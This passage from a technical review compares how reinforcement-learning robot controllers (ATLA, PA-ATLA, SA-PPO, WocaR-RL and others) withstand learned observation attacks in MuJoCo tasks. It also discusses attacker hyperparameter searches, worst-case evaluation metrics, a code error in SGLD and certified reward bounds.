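| HalfCheetah | 1,757 | 725 |
| Ant | 2,127 | 1,419 |

Specialisation is clearest on Hopper. PA-ATLA's agent scores 992 points less there under SA-RL than under PA-AD, so PA-AD can't simply be the stronger attack on that robot. On the other three robots, PA-AD does more damage to both agents, including the one that trained against it. PA-AD's greater strength explains more of the pattern there than specialisation does, although $h$ is positive on all three.

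On Ant, the most extreme case in the cross-test, ATLA's score falls from 3,765 under SA-RL to 220 under PA-AD. Comparison with SA-PPO suggests that the fall reflects PA-AD's strength rather than specialisation against SA-RL. SA-PPO did not train against SA-RL, yet it loses even more (3,807 points, compared with 3,545 for ATLA). ATLA's lead over SA-PPO is also about as large under PA-AD (1,516) as under SA-RL (1,254), so what ATLA learned did carry over, but it was not nearly enough to withstand PA-AD.

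On HalfCheetah, by contrast, ATLA leads SA-PPO by 2,030 points under SA-RL but by only 64 under PA-AD, which is well within the variation between episodes. The lead shrinks less on Hopper, from 696 to 376, and on Walker2d, from 755 to 182. SA-PPO has no memory, so part of ATLA's lead may come from its memory.

ATLA's advantage against its own attacker also seems to depend on long training. When Sun and colleagues cut training by half or more, PA-ATLA scored higher than ATLA even under SA-RL on Ant, by 2,685 to 2,208. The two were about equal on Hopper and Walker2d, and ATLA kept a clear lead only on HalfCheetah.

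### Robust Sarsa as a neutral test

The table shows how much reward two kinds of memoryless agent gained over plain PPO in the 2021 study. One kind was trained with ATLA and the other on the older critic-based attack. Neither method trains on RS, so RS is a useful third attack.

| Robot | ATLA, under RS | ATLA, under SA-RL | Critic-trained, under RS | Critic-trained, under SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
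| Hopper | +1,535 | +340 | +425 | −345 |
| Walker2d | +2,031 | +1,127 | +377 | −353 |
| HalfCheetah | +1,681 | +3,369 | +1,113 | +1,107 |
| Ant | +574 | +905 | +1,021 | +200 |

ATLA improved the score under RS on every robot, and on Hopper and Walker2d it helped more against RS than against the attacker it trained with. This supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that ATLA's robustness generalises to other strong attacks. The critic-trained agents also improved under RS, which follows the gradient of a value function much like their training attack. But on Hopper and Walker2d they became more vulnerable to SA-RL. Robustness seems to carry over more easily from a strong training attack to a weaker one than from a weak training attack to a stronger one, which fits the imbalance between ATLA and PA-ATLA.

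The same study also shows signs of specialisation. RS did more damage than SA-RL to four of the 12 ATLA agents but to only one of the other 16 agents. On HalfCheetah, for example, the memoryless ATLA agent scored 2,170 under RS and 2,709 under SA-RL, a gap of a little under two standard errors. The standard deviations were 2,097 and 80, so RS apparently ruined some episodes and left others almost untouched, while SA-RL slowed the robot by a similar amount every time.

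The other three agents were recurrent, and only one of their gaps, on Walker2d, is clearly larger than chance would explain. Recurrent agents may be harder for SA-RL to attack, whether or not they trained against it.

Under RS, PA-ATLA outscores ATLA by 758 points on Hopper, 727 on Walker2d and 420 on HalfCheetah, and ties it on Ant. Some of this gap reflects PA-ATLA's slightly higher natural reward. Like PA-AD, RS computes its false observations with gradients through the agent's network, so training against PA-AD may prepare agents for RS better than training against SA-RL does.

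### New agents in 2025

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* repeated the cross-test with newly trained agents, averaging over 20 episodes. Its Robust-PPO agents have a memory and the smoothness penalty but train without an attacker, a combination missing from the 2021 study. The scores below are for attackers trained with PPO.

| Robot | Attack | Robust-PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
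|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-RL | 1,528 | 1,806 | 1,020 |
| Hopper | PA-AD | 2,188 | 2,050 | 1,530 |
| Walker2d | SA-RL | 4,101 | 3,416 | 1,765 |
| Walker2d | PA-AD | 3,967 | 3,284 | 1,834 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-RL | 2,839 | 3,504 | 3,306 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-AD | 3,734 | 3,795 | 4,063 |
| Ant | SA-RL | 3,196 | 2,726 | 2,700 |
| Ant | PA-AD | 3,273 | 2,408 | 2,726 |

The benefit of a familiar attacker, $h$, is still positive on all four robots, but it is only 101 to 233 points and clearly exceeds the variation between episodes only on Ant. PA-AD is no longer generally stronger, since it does less damage than SA-RL to both alternating agents on Hopper and HalfCheetah. In Andam and colleagues' 2026 tests, PA-AD was also rarely the most damaging learned attack.

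ATLA's agent also no longer collapses on Ant, scoring 2,408 under PA-AD, compared with 220 in 2022. The 2022 agent may have been unusually fragile, since both studies report a single agent of median robustness. The 2025 attackers may also have been weaker. They reduced the plain PPO agent on Ant to 143, whereas Sun and colleagues' PA-AD attacker reduced theirs to −2,580. This comparison is rough, because the 2025 plain agent probably has a memory and the earlier one did not.

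On Ant, Robust-PPO beats both alternating methods under both attacks, so training an attacker appears to have added nothing there. The table shows a similar pattern on Walker2d. However, when the SA-RL attacker learns with SAC instead of PPO, Robust-PPO's score on Walker2d falls to 293, while ATLA scores 2,359 and PA-ATLA 2,574. Training against PPO attackers therefore seems to have given some protection against attackers that use a different learning algorithm, which smoothing and memory alone did not.

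The study also trained a SAC agent in alternation with a PPO attacker. On HalfCheetah, an old and supposedly weak critic-based attack lowered this agent's reward to 1,823, below its score under any of the four learned attackers (2,052 to 3,206). An attack that has little effect on one type of agent can therefore do the most damage to another. SAC's critic estimates $Q$, unlike PPO's, and the paper argues that an attacker who uses this critic can come close to the strongest possible attack.

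### Attackers outside the training assumptions

All these attackers keep to the agent's usual budget. A larger budget lets them show the agent false observations unlike any it has seen, and there is little evidence on how well agents trained by alternating methods perform then. Sun and colleagues report that their PA-ATLA agent lost only 12% of its score on BankHeist when the budget tripled, but they don't state which budget it trained with.

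Their tests of RADIAL, a defence that trains no attacker, show that robustness can fail suddenly as the attack budget grows, so good results at one budget are a poor guide to results at a larger one. On the Atari game RoadRunner, a DQN agent trained with RADIAL scored 38,214 under PA-AD at a budget of 1/255 but only 1,366 at 3/255. The score of a RADIAL agent that used a different learning algorithm, A3C, barely changed, from 30,550 to 29,768.

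Weaker attacks can't push an agent below its true worst case, but the agent may still score much lower than it could. An ATLA agent may never see a true observation during training, so even an episode with no attack is unfamiliar to it. In 2021, the memoryless ATLA agent on Hopper scored 2,559 with no attack and 3,497 under the critic-based attack, which may mean it had come to rely on disturbed observations. But SA-PPO's Ant agent, which had never trained under attack, also scored higher under that attack than without it, so the Hopper result isn't conclusive.

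Mixing in clean observations may help. In the 2025 study, collecting half of the agent's data with attacked observations and half with clean ones generally worked well for the study's own methods. Using only attacked observations made one of those methods too pessimistic on Ant.

Liang and colleagues examined attacks whose errors change gradually. They argue that real disturbances behave this way, since a wind blowing south-east now is unlikely to blow north-west a moment later. If the false observation differs from the true one by $p_t$ at step $t$, their attacker must satisfy

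$$\|p_t\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\| \le \bar\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ is usually $\varepsilon/5$. Moving a reading from one end of its permitted range to the other then takes ten steps. At $\bar\varepsilon = 2\varepsilon$ the extra limit has no effect.

This limit only removes options, so the best linked attack can't do more damage than the best ordinary one. Yet when Liang and colleagues attacked a WocaR-RL agent with different limits, the attack did the most damage at a tight limit of 0.02 and became less effective as they loosened it. They attribute this to strong attacks being easier to find among fewer choices. Steady pressure in one direction can also unbalance a robot more than alternating errors, and the WocaR-RL agent tended to fall to one side. The result suggests that the ordinary attackers in earlier tests had not found the worst case.

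Liang and colleagues also report that GRAD, which trained on linked attacks, scored on average 45% higher against such attacks than the strongest earlier defence, though it trained for much longer.

### Preparing several policies

An agent prepared for the worst case may be too cautious for the attacks it actually meets. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why real attackers may be weaker than the theoretical worst case. Well-protected sensors may limit how often and how strongly attackers can interfere, and the best attack is hard to learn. The paper therefore proposes PROTECTED, which trains several policies and chooses among them during use.

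As an illustration, suppose a fast policy earns 5,000 without an attack and 500 under one, while a cautious policy earns 3,000 either way. Worst-case training selects the cautious policy, which earns 2,000 less in every episode without an attack. If an attacker interferes in fewer than 44% of episodes, the fast policy earns more on average. The attack rate is unknown in advance, but the agent can learn from its rewards which policy is doing better.

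PROTECTED measures success by regret. Over $T$ episodes in which the attacker uses policies $\nu^1,\ldots,\nu^T$ and the agent uses $\pi^1,\ldots,\pi^T$, the regret is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi\circ\nu^t) - J(\pi^t\circ\nu^t)\big].$$

Regret is the reward the agent gave up by not using the best single policy throughout. Ideally, the regret per episode would shrink towards zero whatever the attacker did. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always achieve this at a reasonable rate if the comparison includes every possible policy, even when the attacker has only one false observation available in each state. Their counterexample requires the attacker to make the agent confuse states with very different rewards and transitions, so the result may not apply to robots whose readings an attacker can shift only slightly.

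The problem becomes manageable if the agent competes only with a finite set of $K$ saved policies. PROTECTED then uses EXP3, a standard algorithm for repeated choices with unknown and changing rewards:

1. The program starts with equal probabilities for all the saved policies.
2. It draws one policy, runs it for a whole episode and records the total reward.
3. It divides that reward by the probability of having drawn the policy, so that rarely chosen policies get a fair estimate, and adds the result to the policy's running total.
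4. It recalculates the probabilities, giving exponentially more weight to policies with higher totals, and returns to step 2.

If an episode has $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, the expected regret per episode against the saved policies is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}.$$

With five policies, this bound takes about 12,900 episodes to fall to 5% of the largest possible return. The agent may learn faster than the bound guarantees, but a large set of policies slows adaptation. A small set may leave out a policy that would do much better against some attacker, and the resulting shortfall adds to the regret.

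To keep the set small, PROTECTED repeatedly searches during training for a policy that no mixture of the saved ones dominates, and adds it to the set. A mixture dominates a policy if it does at least as well against every attacker. In the example, a third policy that earns 3,500 without an attack and 1,500 under one would be redundant, because tossing a coin between the fast and cautious policies earns more on average in both cases (4,000 and 1,750). Liu and colleagues prove that some finite set leaves no shortfall, but also that some problems need a fairly large set even to come close.

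In MuJoCo experiments, Liu and colleagues report that PROTECTED achieves higher natural reward and better robustness than earlier defences, and that it adapts to unknown and changing attackers. GRAD also produces a mixture of agents, but it fixes the probability of using each agent after training, while PROTECTED keeps adjusting these probabilities.

The method suits a robot that repeats a task many times and can measure its true reward after each attempt. It offers much less protection if a single failure would be very harmful. An attacker could wait until the agent favours its fast policy before attacking, and the regret bound would still hold because it averages that loss over many episodes.

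## How hard must one search for attackers before calling an agent robust?

A worst-attack reward depends on the attackers as well as on the agent. Let $\tilde J(\pi)$ be the agent's expected reward under the strongest attacker within the budget, and suppose testers train attackers $\nu_1,\ldots,\nu_n$ against it. Then

$$\tilde J(\pi) \;\le\; \min_{i}\, J(\pi\circ\nu_i).$$

Studies report an agent's lowest return against the attackers they tested, which is only an upper bound on its return in the true worst case. Adding attackers can lower this bound but never raise it. If all the attackers are badly tuned, the bound stays high and a fragile agent looks safe.

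The inequality applies to expected rewards, but testers estimate these from a sample of episodes. The lowest of many noisy averages tends to be too low. With 200 equally strong attackers, it would typically lie about 2.7 standard errors below the true value. Testers can correct this by running the attacker with the lowest average again on new episodes. Missing a strong attacker can cause much larger errors.

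### One good setting in 216

In 2022, Sun and colleagues measured how much an attacker's settings matter. They attacked the plain PPO agent on Walker2d, which earns a reward of 4,472 when nobody attacks it, and tried 216 combinations of settings for both SA-RL and PA-AD. The combinations varied the attacker's two learning rates, its entropy bonus and PPO's clipping limit.

Only one SA-RL setting brought the reward down to between 1,000 and 2,000. Most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, so a tester who tried one of those would have concluded that an undefended agent was robust. PA-AD was much easier to tune. About a tenth of its settings reduced the reward to between 500 and 1,000, and another tenth to between 1,000 and 2,000.

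These shares give a rough idea of how long a search must be. A tester who picked settings at random from the grid would need about 650 tries for a 95% chance of finding the one good SA-RL setting. With PA-AD, 14 tries would be enough for the same chance of finding a setting that brings the reward below 2,000.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues ran a narrower search, training 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers per agent with learning rates close to values that already worked, and did find an attacker that reduced the same Walker2d agent's reward to 1,086. With a defended agent, though, nobody knows in advance how much damage is possible, so a tester can't tell whether a search failed because the agent is robust or because the attackers were poor.

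Some later searches appear to have been shorter. In *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024), Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham trained PA-AD attackers for 500 episodes for every agent and task. If an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, that is at most 500,000 steps, a quarter of what Sun and colleagues used on the smaller robots. Belaire and colleagues report four scores for WocaR-RL under this attack, ranging from 2,387 to 4,148. In 2026, newly trained WocaR-RL agents scored between 51 and 727 under PA-AD. The agents differ, so differences in the search may explain only part of the gap.

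### 2,328 attackers per agent

The 2026 scores come from Andam and colleagues, who ran by far the largest search to date. They trained attackers with every combination of the settings below, using three random seeds per combination.

| Attack | Settings varied | Combinations | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS | learning rate, smoothness of the value function, averaging rate | 144 | 432 |
| SA-RL | two learning rates, entropy bonus, how the budget is enforced, initial randomness | 200 | 600 |
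| PA-AD | two learning rates, entropy bonus, clipping limit, type of network unit | 432 | 1,296 |

That makes 2,328 attackers per agent. Testing six defences took about 8,292 CPU-hours for each robot, or roughly 36 minutes per attacker. On a 64-core machine, this would take more than five days per robot. These times exclude tuning the defences.

Andam and colleagues argue that such a large search is necessary because good settings for attacking one defence often fail against another. To test this, they took the 5% of PA-AD settings that did the most damage, about 22 of the 432, for each of six defences. They compared these sets in pairs and found low Jaccard similarity, which is the number of settings in both sets divided by the number in either.

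The measure exaggerates the differences somewhat. Two defences that shared half of their 22 best settings would have a similarity of only 0.33. If many settings do about equally well, which of them reach the top 5% is also a matter of chance. A more direct test would be to use the best setting against one defence on a second defence, and compare the damage it does with that of the best setting found for the second.

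Random search may need less compute than a grid search. Andam and colleagues tried it with RS against PA-ATLA agents, drawing 7, 14, 28 or 56 settings from the same ranges as the grid. The larger samples came close to the strongest attacks on the grid, but no sample produced a stronger one. A few dozen random settings may be enough for a quick check during development, at least for RS.

### Why the average misleads

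Testers who use thousands of attackers must also decide how to combine the results. In a made-up example with 100 attackers, agent A scores 4,000 against 97 of them and 100 against the other three, while agent B scores 3,000 against every attacker.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all attackers | 3,883 | 3,000 |
| Median | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Mean over the worst 20% | 3,415 | 3,000 |
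| Mean over the worst 5% | 1,660 | 3,000 |
| Minimum | 100 | 3,000 |

The mean and median favour agent A, although anyone who finds one of the three strong attackers can ruin its performance. In Andam and colleagues' experiments with five real agents and 432 PA-AD attackers, the mean and median also ranked an agent with catastrophic failures first, ahead of one that had none.

They recommend the minimum together with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of attackers. A small $\alpha$ suits uses in which even a rare failure is unacceptable. The choice of $\alpha$ can change the ranking: on Walker2d, Advis scored higher than the smoothness penalty when $\alpha$ was at most 2%, but lower when $\alpha$ was larger.

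Earlier work often judged agents by their plain average reward across attacks, and Sun and colleagues included random noise among those attacks. By their average, SA-PPO beats ATLA on Walker2d by 3,259 to 3,178, but under PA-AD, the most damaging attack on both, ATLA leads by 1,224 to 1,042.

CVaR has its own weakness because it depends on which attackers the testers include. Adding useless settings to the grid raises an agent's CVaR but leaves the minimum unchanged. PA-AD supplies 56% of the attackers in the 2026 study only because its grid is larger. CVaR describes the risk from an opponent who picks settings from this grid at random, whereas a determined opponent would keep searching for the best one.

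The method of averaging over episodes also matters. Andam and colleagues ran each attack for 1,000 episodes and reported the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. This resists outliers but discards the worst quarter of episodes, so it would barely change if an attack made a robot fall in one episode out of five. The 2021 and 2022 studies used the ordinary average, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Andam and colleagues.

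### Results for ATLA and the smoothness penalty

The table gives the lowest reward that each type of attack achieved in the 2026 study.

| Robot | Training | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Smoothness penalty | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 2,577 | 1,934 | 2,115 |
| Hopper | Smoothness penalty | 3,555 | 1,363 | 1,129 | 1,141 |
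| Hopper | ATLA | 3,261 | 869 | 1,452 | 896 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,106 | 615 | 772 | 856 |
| Walker2d | Smoothness penalty | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |

Under the worst attack on each agent, ATLA agents receive less reward than agents trained with the smoothness penalty on all three robots, and the gap is largest on HalfCheetah. PA-ATLA agents receive the least reward of the three methods on Hopper (615), but on Walker2d they receive 1,624, four times as much as agents trained with the penalty.

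On Walker2d, even the best of 600 SA-RL attackers left the PA-ATLA agent with 4,701 points, while RS reduced it to 1,624, so the SA-RL search missed the true worst case by more than 3,000 points. RS was the most damaging attack on ten of the 18 agents in the study's main results. The true worst case could therefore be well below the reported minimum, particularly for agents that are hard for PPO attackers to exploit.

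### What the 2026 results refute

The results agree with the 2021 paper's tables, in which memoryless ATLA was no more robust than SA-PPO. They also cast doubt on any robustness claim based on a few dozen attackers.

The 2026 results don't refute the strongest results from 2021, which came from ATLA agents with memory and the smoothness penalty. The 2026 ATLA agents had neither. Andam and colleagues could not easily have attacked the original agents, because the saved files load only with the old code and an unmaintained version of the simulator. Their main comparison also has no plain PPO agent, so it can't show whether ATLA is better than no defence.

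Short training may explain much of ATLA's poor results. The table below compares the 2026 scores with the worst-attack rewards of memoryless ATLA agents from 2021 and of the agents Sun and colleagues trained for only 2 million steps in 2022.

| Robot | ATLA, 5 million (2021) | ATLA, 2 million (2022) | ATLA, 2 million (2026) | PA-ATLA, 2 million (2022) | PA-ATLA, 2 million (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
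| Hopper | 976 | 477 | 869 | 1,024 | 615 |
| Walker2d | 2,213 | 516 | 222 | 1,072 | 1,624 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,170 | 856 | 343 | 1,670 | 1,934 |

The two sets of briefly trained agents have broadly similar scores, although the 2022 agents faced far fewer attackers. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, PA-ATLA even scored higher in 2026 than in 2022. The comparison is rough because the simulator versions and averaging methods differ, but it gives little reason to think that the larger search alone revealed ATLA's weakness.

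Poor tuning may also have hurt ATLA's results in 2026. Andam and colleagues list learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00025 for its training attacker, though they print one value twice, perhaps by mistake. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used 0.001 for the attacker's policy on Hopper and HalfCheetah. They also gave the agent an entropy bonus of 0.01 on Hopper, while the largest in the 2026 search was 0.001. If the printed list is right, the search could not have found the 2021 settings for either robot.

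Andam and colleagues also propose their own method, Advis, which ranked first on all three robots. They chose every method's settings by testing against the same attackers, which treats the methods alike but may overstate the robustness of all of them. They left ATLA and PA-ATLA out of their additional tests, which used another learning algorithm, another robot and other budgets.

### An error that spread through the code

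The code for WocaR-RL builds on the code for ATLA, which in turn builds on the code for SA-PPO. Andam and colleagues traced one mistake through this chain, in the SGLD search for the observation that most changes the agent's action. If $D(\hat s)$ measures the change in action, the search should repeat the step

$$\hat s_{k+1} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\hat s_k + \eta\,\nabla D(\hat s_k) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\zeta\Big),$$

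where $\eta$ is the step size, $\zeta$ is random noise, $\beta$ controls how strong the noise is, and "proj" clips the result to the budget. The original code multiplied the noise by $\eta$ a second time. With a budget of 0.15 divided into ten steps, $\eta$ is 0.015, which makes the noise 67 times too weak.

With almost no noise, the search barely moves from the true observation, where the gradient is zero, so the policy appears smooth even if it is not. The problem is worst early in training, when SA-PPO uses a budget close to zero and a tiny step size.

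Correcting the mistake doesn't make SGLD accurate. Andam and colleagues found that ten SGLD steps gave far smaller estimates of the change than convex relaxation did. The gap is probably partly because convex relaxation overestimates the change. A single step of power iteration gave a better estimate than SGLD.

They found other mismatches between papers and code. For example, RADIAL's code used a different training loss from the one in its paper. Their own appendix also leaves the director's target out of its formula for PA-AD. This is probably a misprint, because without the target most of the settings they varied would have no effect on the attack.

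### Other re-tests

In 2025, Li and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent check on the smoothness penalty. They used the official code to train 17 agents per method and reported the median agent's results under six attacks, including RS, SA-RL and PA-AD. The table compares the worst-attack rewards of agents trained with the penalty across four studies. The 2022 figures are for the 2021 agents under PA-AD.

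| Robot | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 856 | 1,286 | 1,129 |
| Walker2d | 2,908 | 1,042 | 997 | 401 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 2,512 | 1,443 | 3,796 |
| Ant | 2,511 | −1,296 | 2,355 | – |

The Hopper scores agree fairly well across studies, and agents look less robust on Walker2d in each new study. But on HalfCheetah, the agent trained with the penalty scored more than twice as high in 2026 as in 2025, despite facing thousands of attackers. Differences in code, tuning and training runs can evidently affect scores more than differences in the search for attackers.

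The ranking of defences varies as well. In 2025, WocaR-RL beat the penalty on HalfCheetah by 2,270 to 1,443, but in 2026 the penalty won by 3,796 to −89. Li and colleagues are not neutral either, since their own method, BARPO, had the highest worst-attack reward on all four of their robots.

*RAT* (2024) re-tested PA-ATLA on robot manipulation tasks, using agents trained with SAC. It introduced an attacker that pushes agents towards a chosen behaviour, and a defence against it, RAT-WocaR. PA-ATLA's average score under the RAT, PA-AD and SA-RL attacks ranged from 389 to 538 across four tasks, while RAT-WocaR's ranged from 559 to 2,052. The older attacks were still useful because, on each task, either PA-AD or SA-RL lowered PA-ATLA's score more than RAT did.

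The 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues included recurrent ATLA with the penalty but did not include a learned observation attacker, so the strongest version of ATLA has not been tested against an attacker search on the 2026 scale.

### Bounds from below

Testing more attackers can only lower the upper bound on an agent's worst-case reward. To show that the agent is robust, testers need a lower bound that holds for every permitted attacker. Convex relaxation came close to providing one for SA-DQN on BankHeist, where it proved that more than 98% of the agent's decisions would stay the same under any permitted attack. This kind of proof doesn't carry over directly to an agent that controls a robot's torques, because almost any false reading changes the torques a little.

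Policy smoothing takes another approach. The program adds random Gaussian noise to every observation before the agent reads it. An attacker can then shift the centre of the noise, but most of the readings the agent might receive remain possible either way. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses this method with a limit $\tau$ on the total size of all the changes $\delta_t$ in an episode, $\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le \tau$. If the return exceeds some level $C$ with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, then under any such attack

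$$\Pr(\text{return} > C) \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \tau/\sigma\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard bell curve. For example, if $p$ is 0.9 and $\tau$ is half of $\sigma$, the probability under attack is at least 0.78. Combining such bounds for many values of $C$ gives a lower bound on the expected return.

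The guarantee is far too weak for the usual robot tests, which limit the change to each reading at each step but not the total change. A Hopper attacker may change 11 readings by 0.075 at each of 1,000 steps, so $\tau$ is $0.075\sqrt{11 \times 1000}$, or about 7.9. Reducing $\tau/\sigma$ even to 1 would require noise nearly eight times the normal spread of the readings, which would leave the robot with almost no usable information from them. For Ant, $\tau$ is about 50. *CAMP in the Odyssey* trains agents to withstand larger attacks, but the certified return still falls as the permitted attack grows, and its agents choose among a finite set of actions.

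Two other methods give different guarantees. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average total reward when an attacker changes the observation at every step. This attacker can react to earlier noise, so the standard argument for image classifiers does not apply directly. The bound is instead based on how far an attack can change the probability distribution of the observations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) bounds an exponential utility, which can give bad episodes more weight than an ordinary average.

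All three certificates apply only to the agent with noise added. To certify an ATLA agent this way, testers would have to run it with that noise and accept any loss of natural reward, then attack the same noisy agent to measure the gap between its lower and upper bounds.
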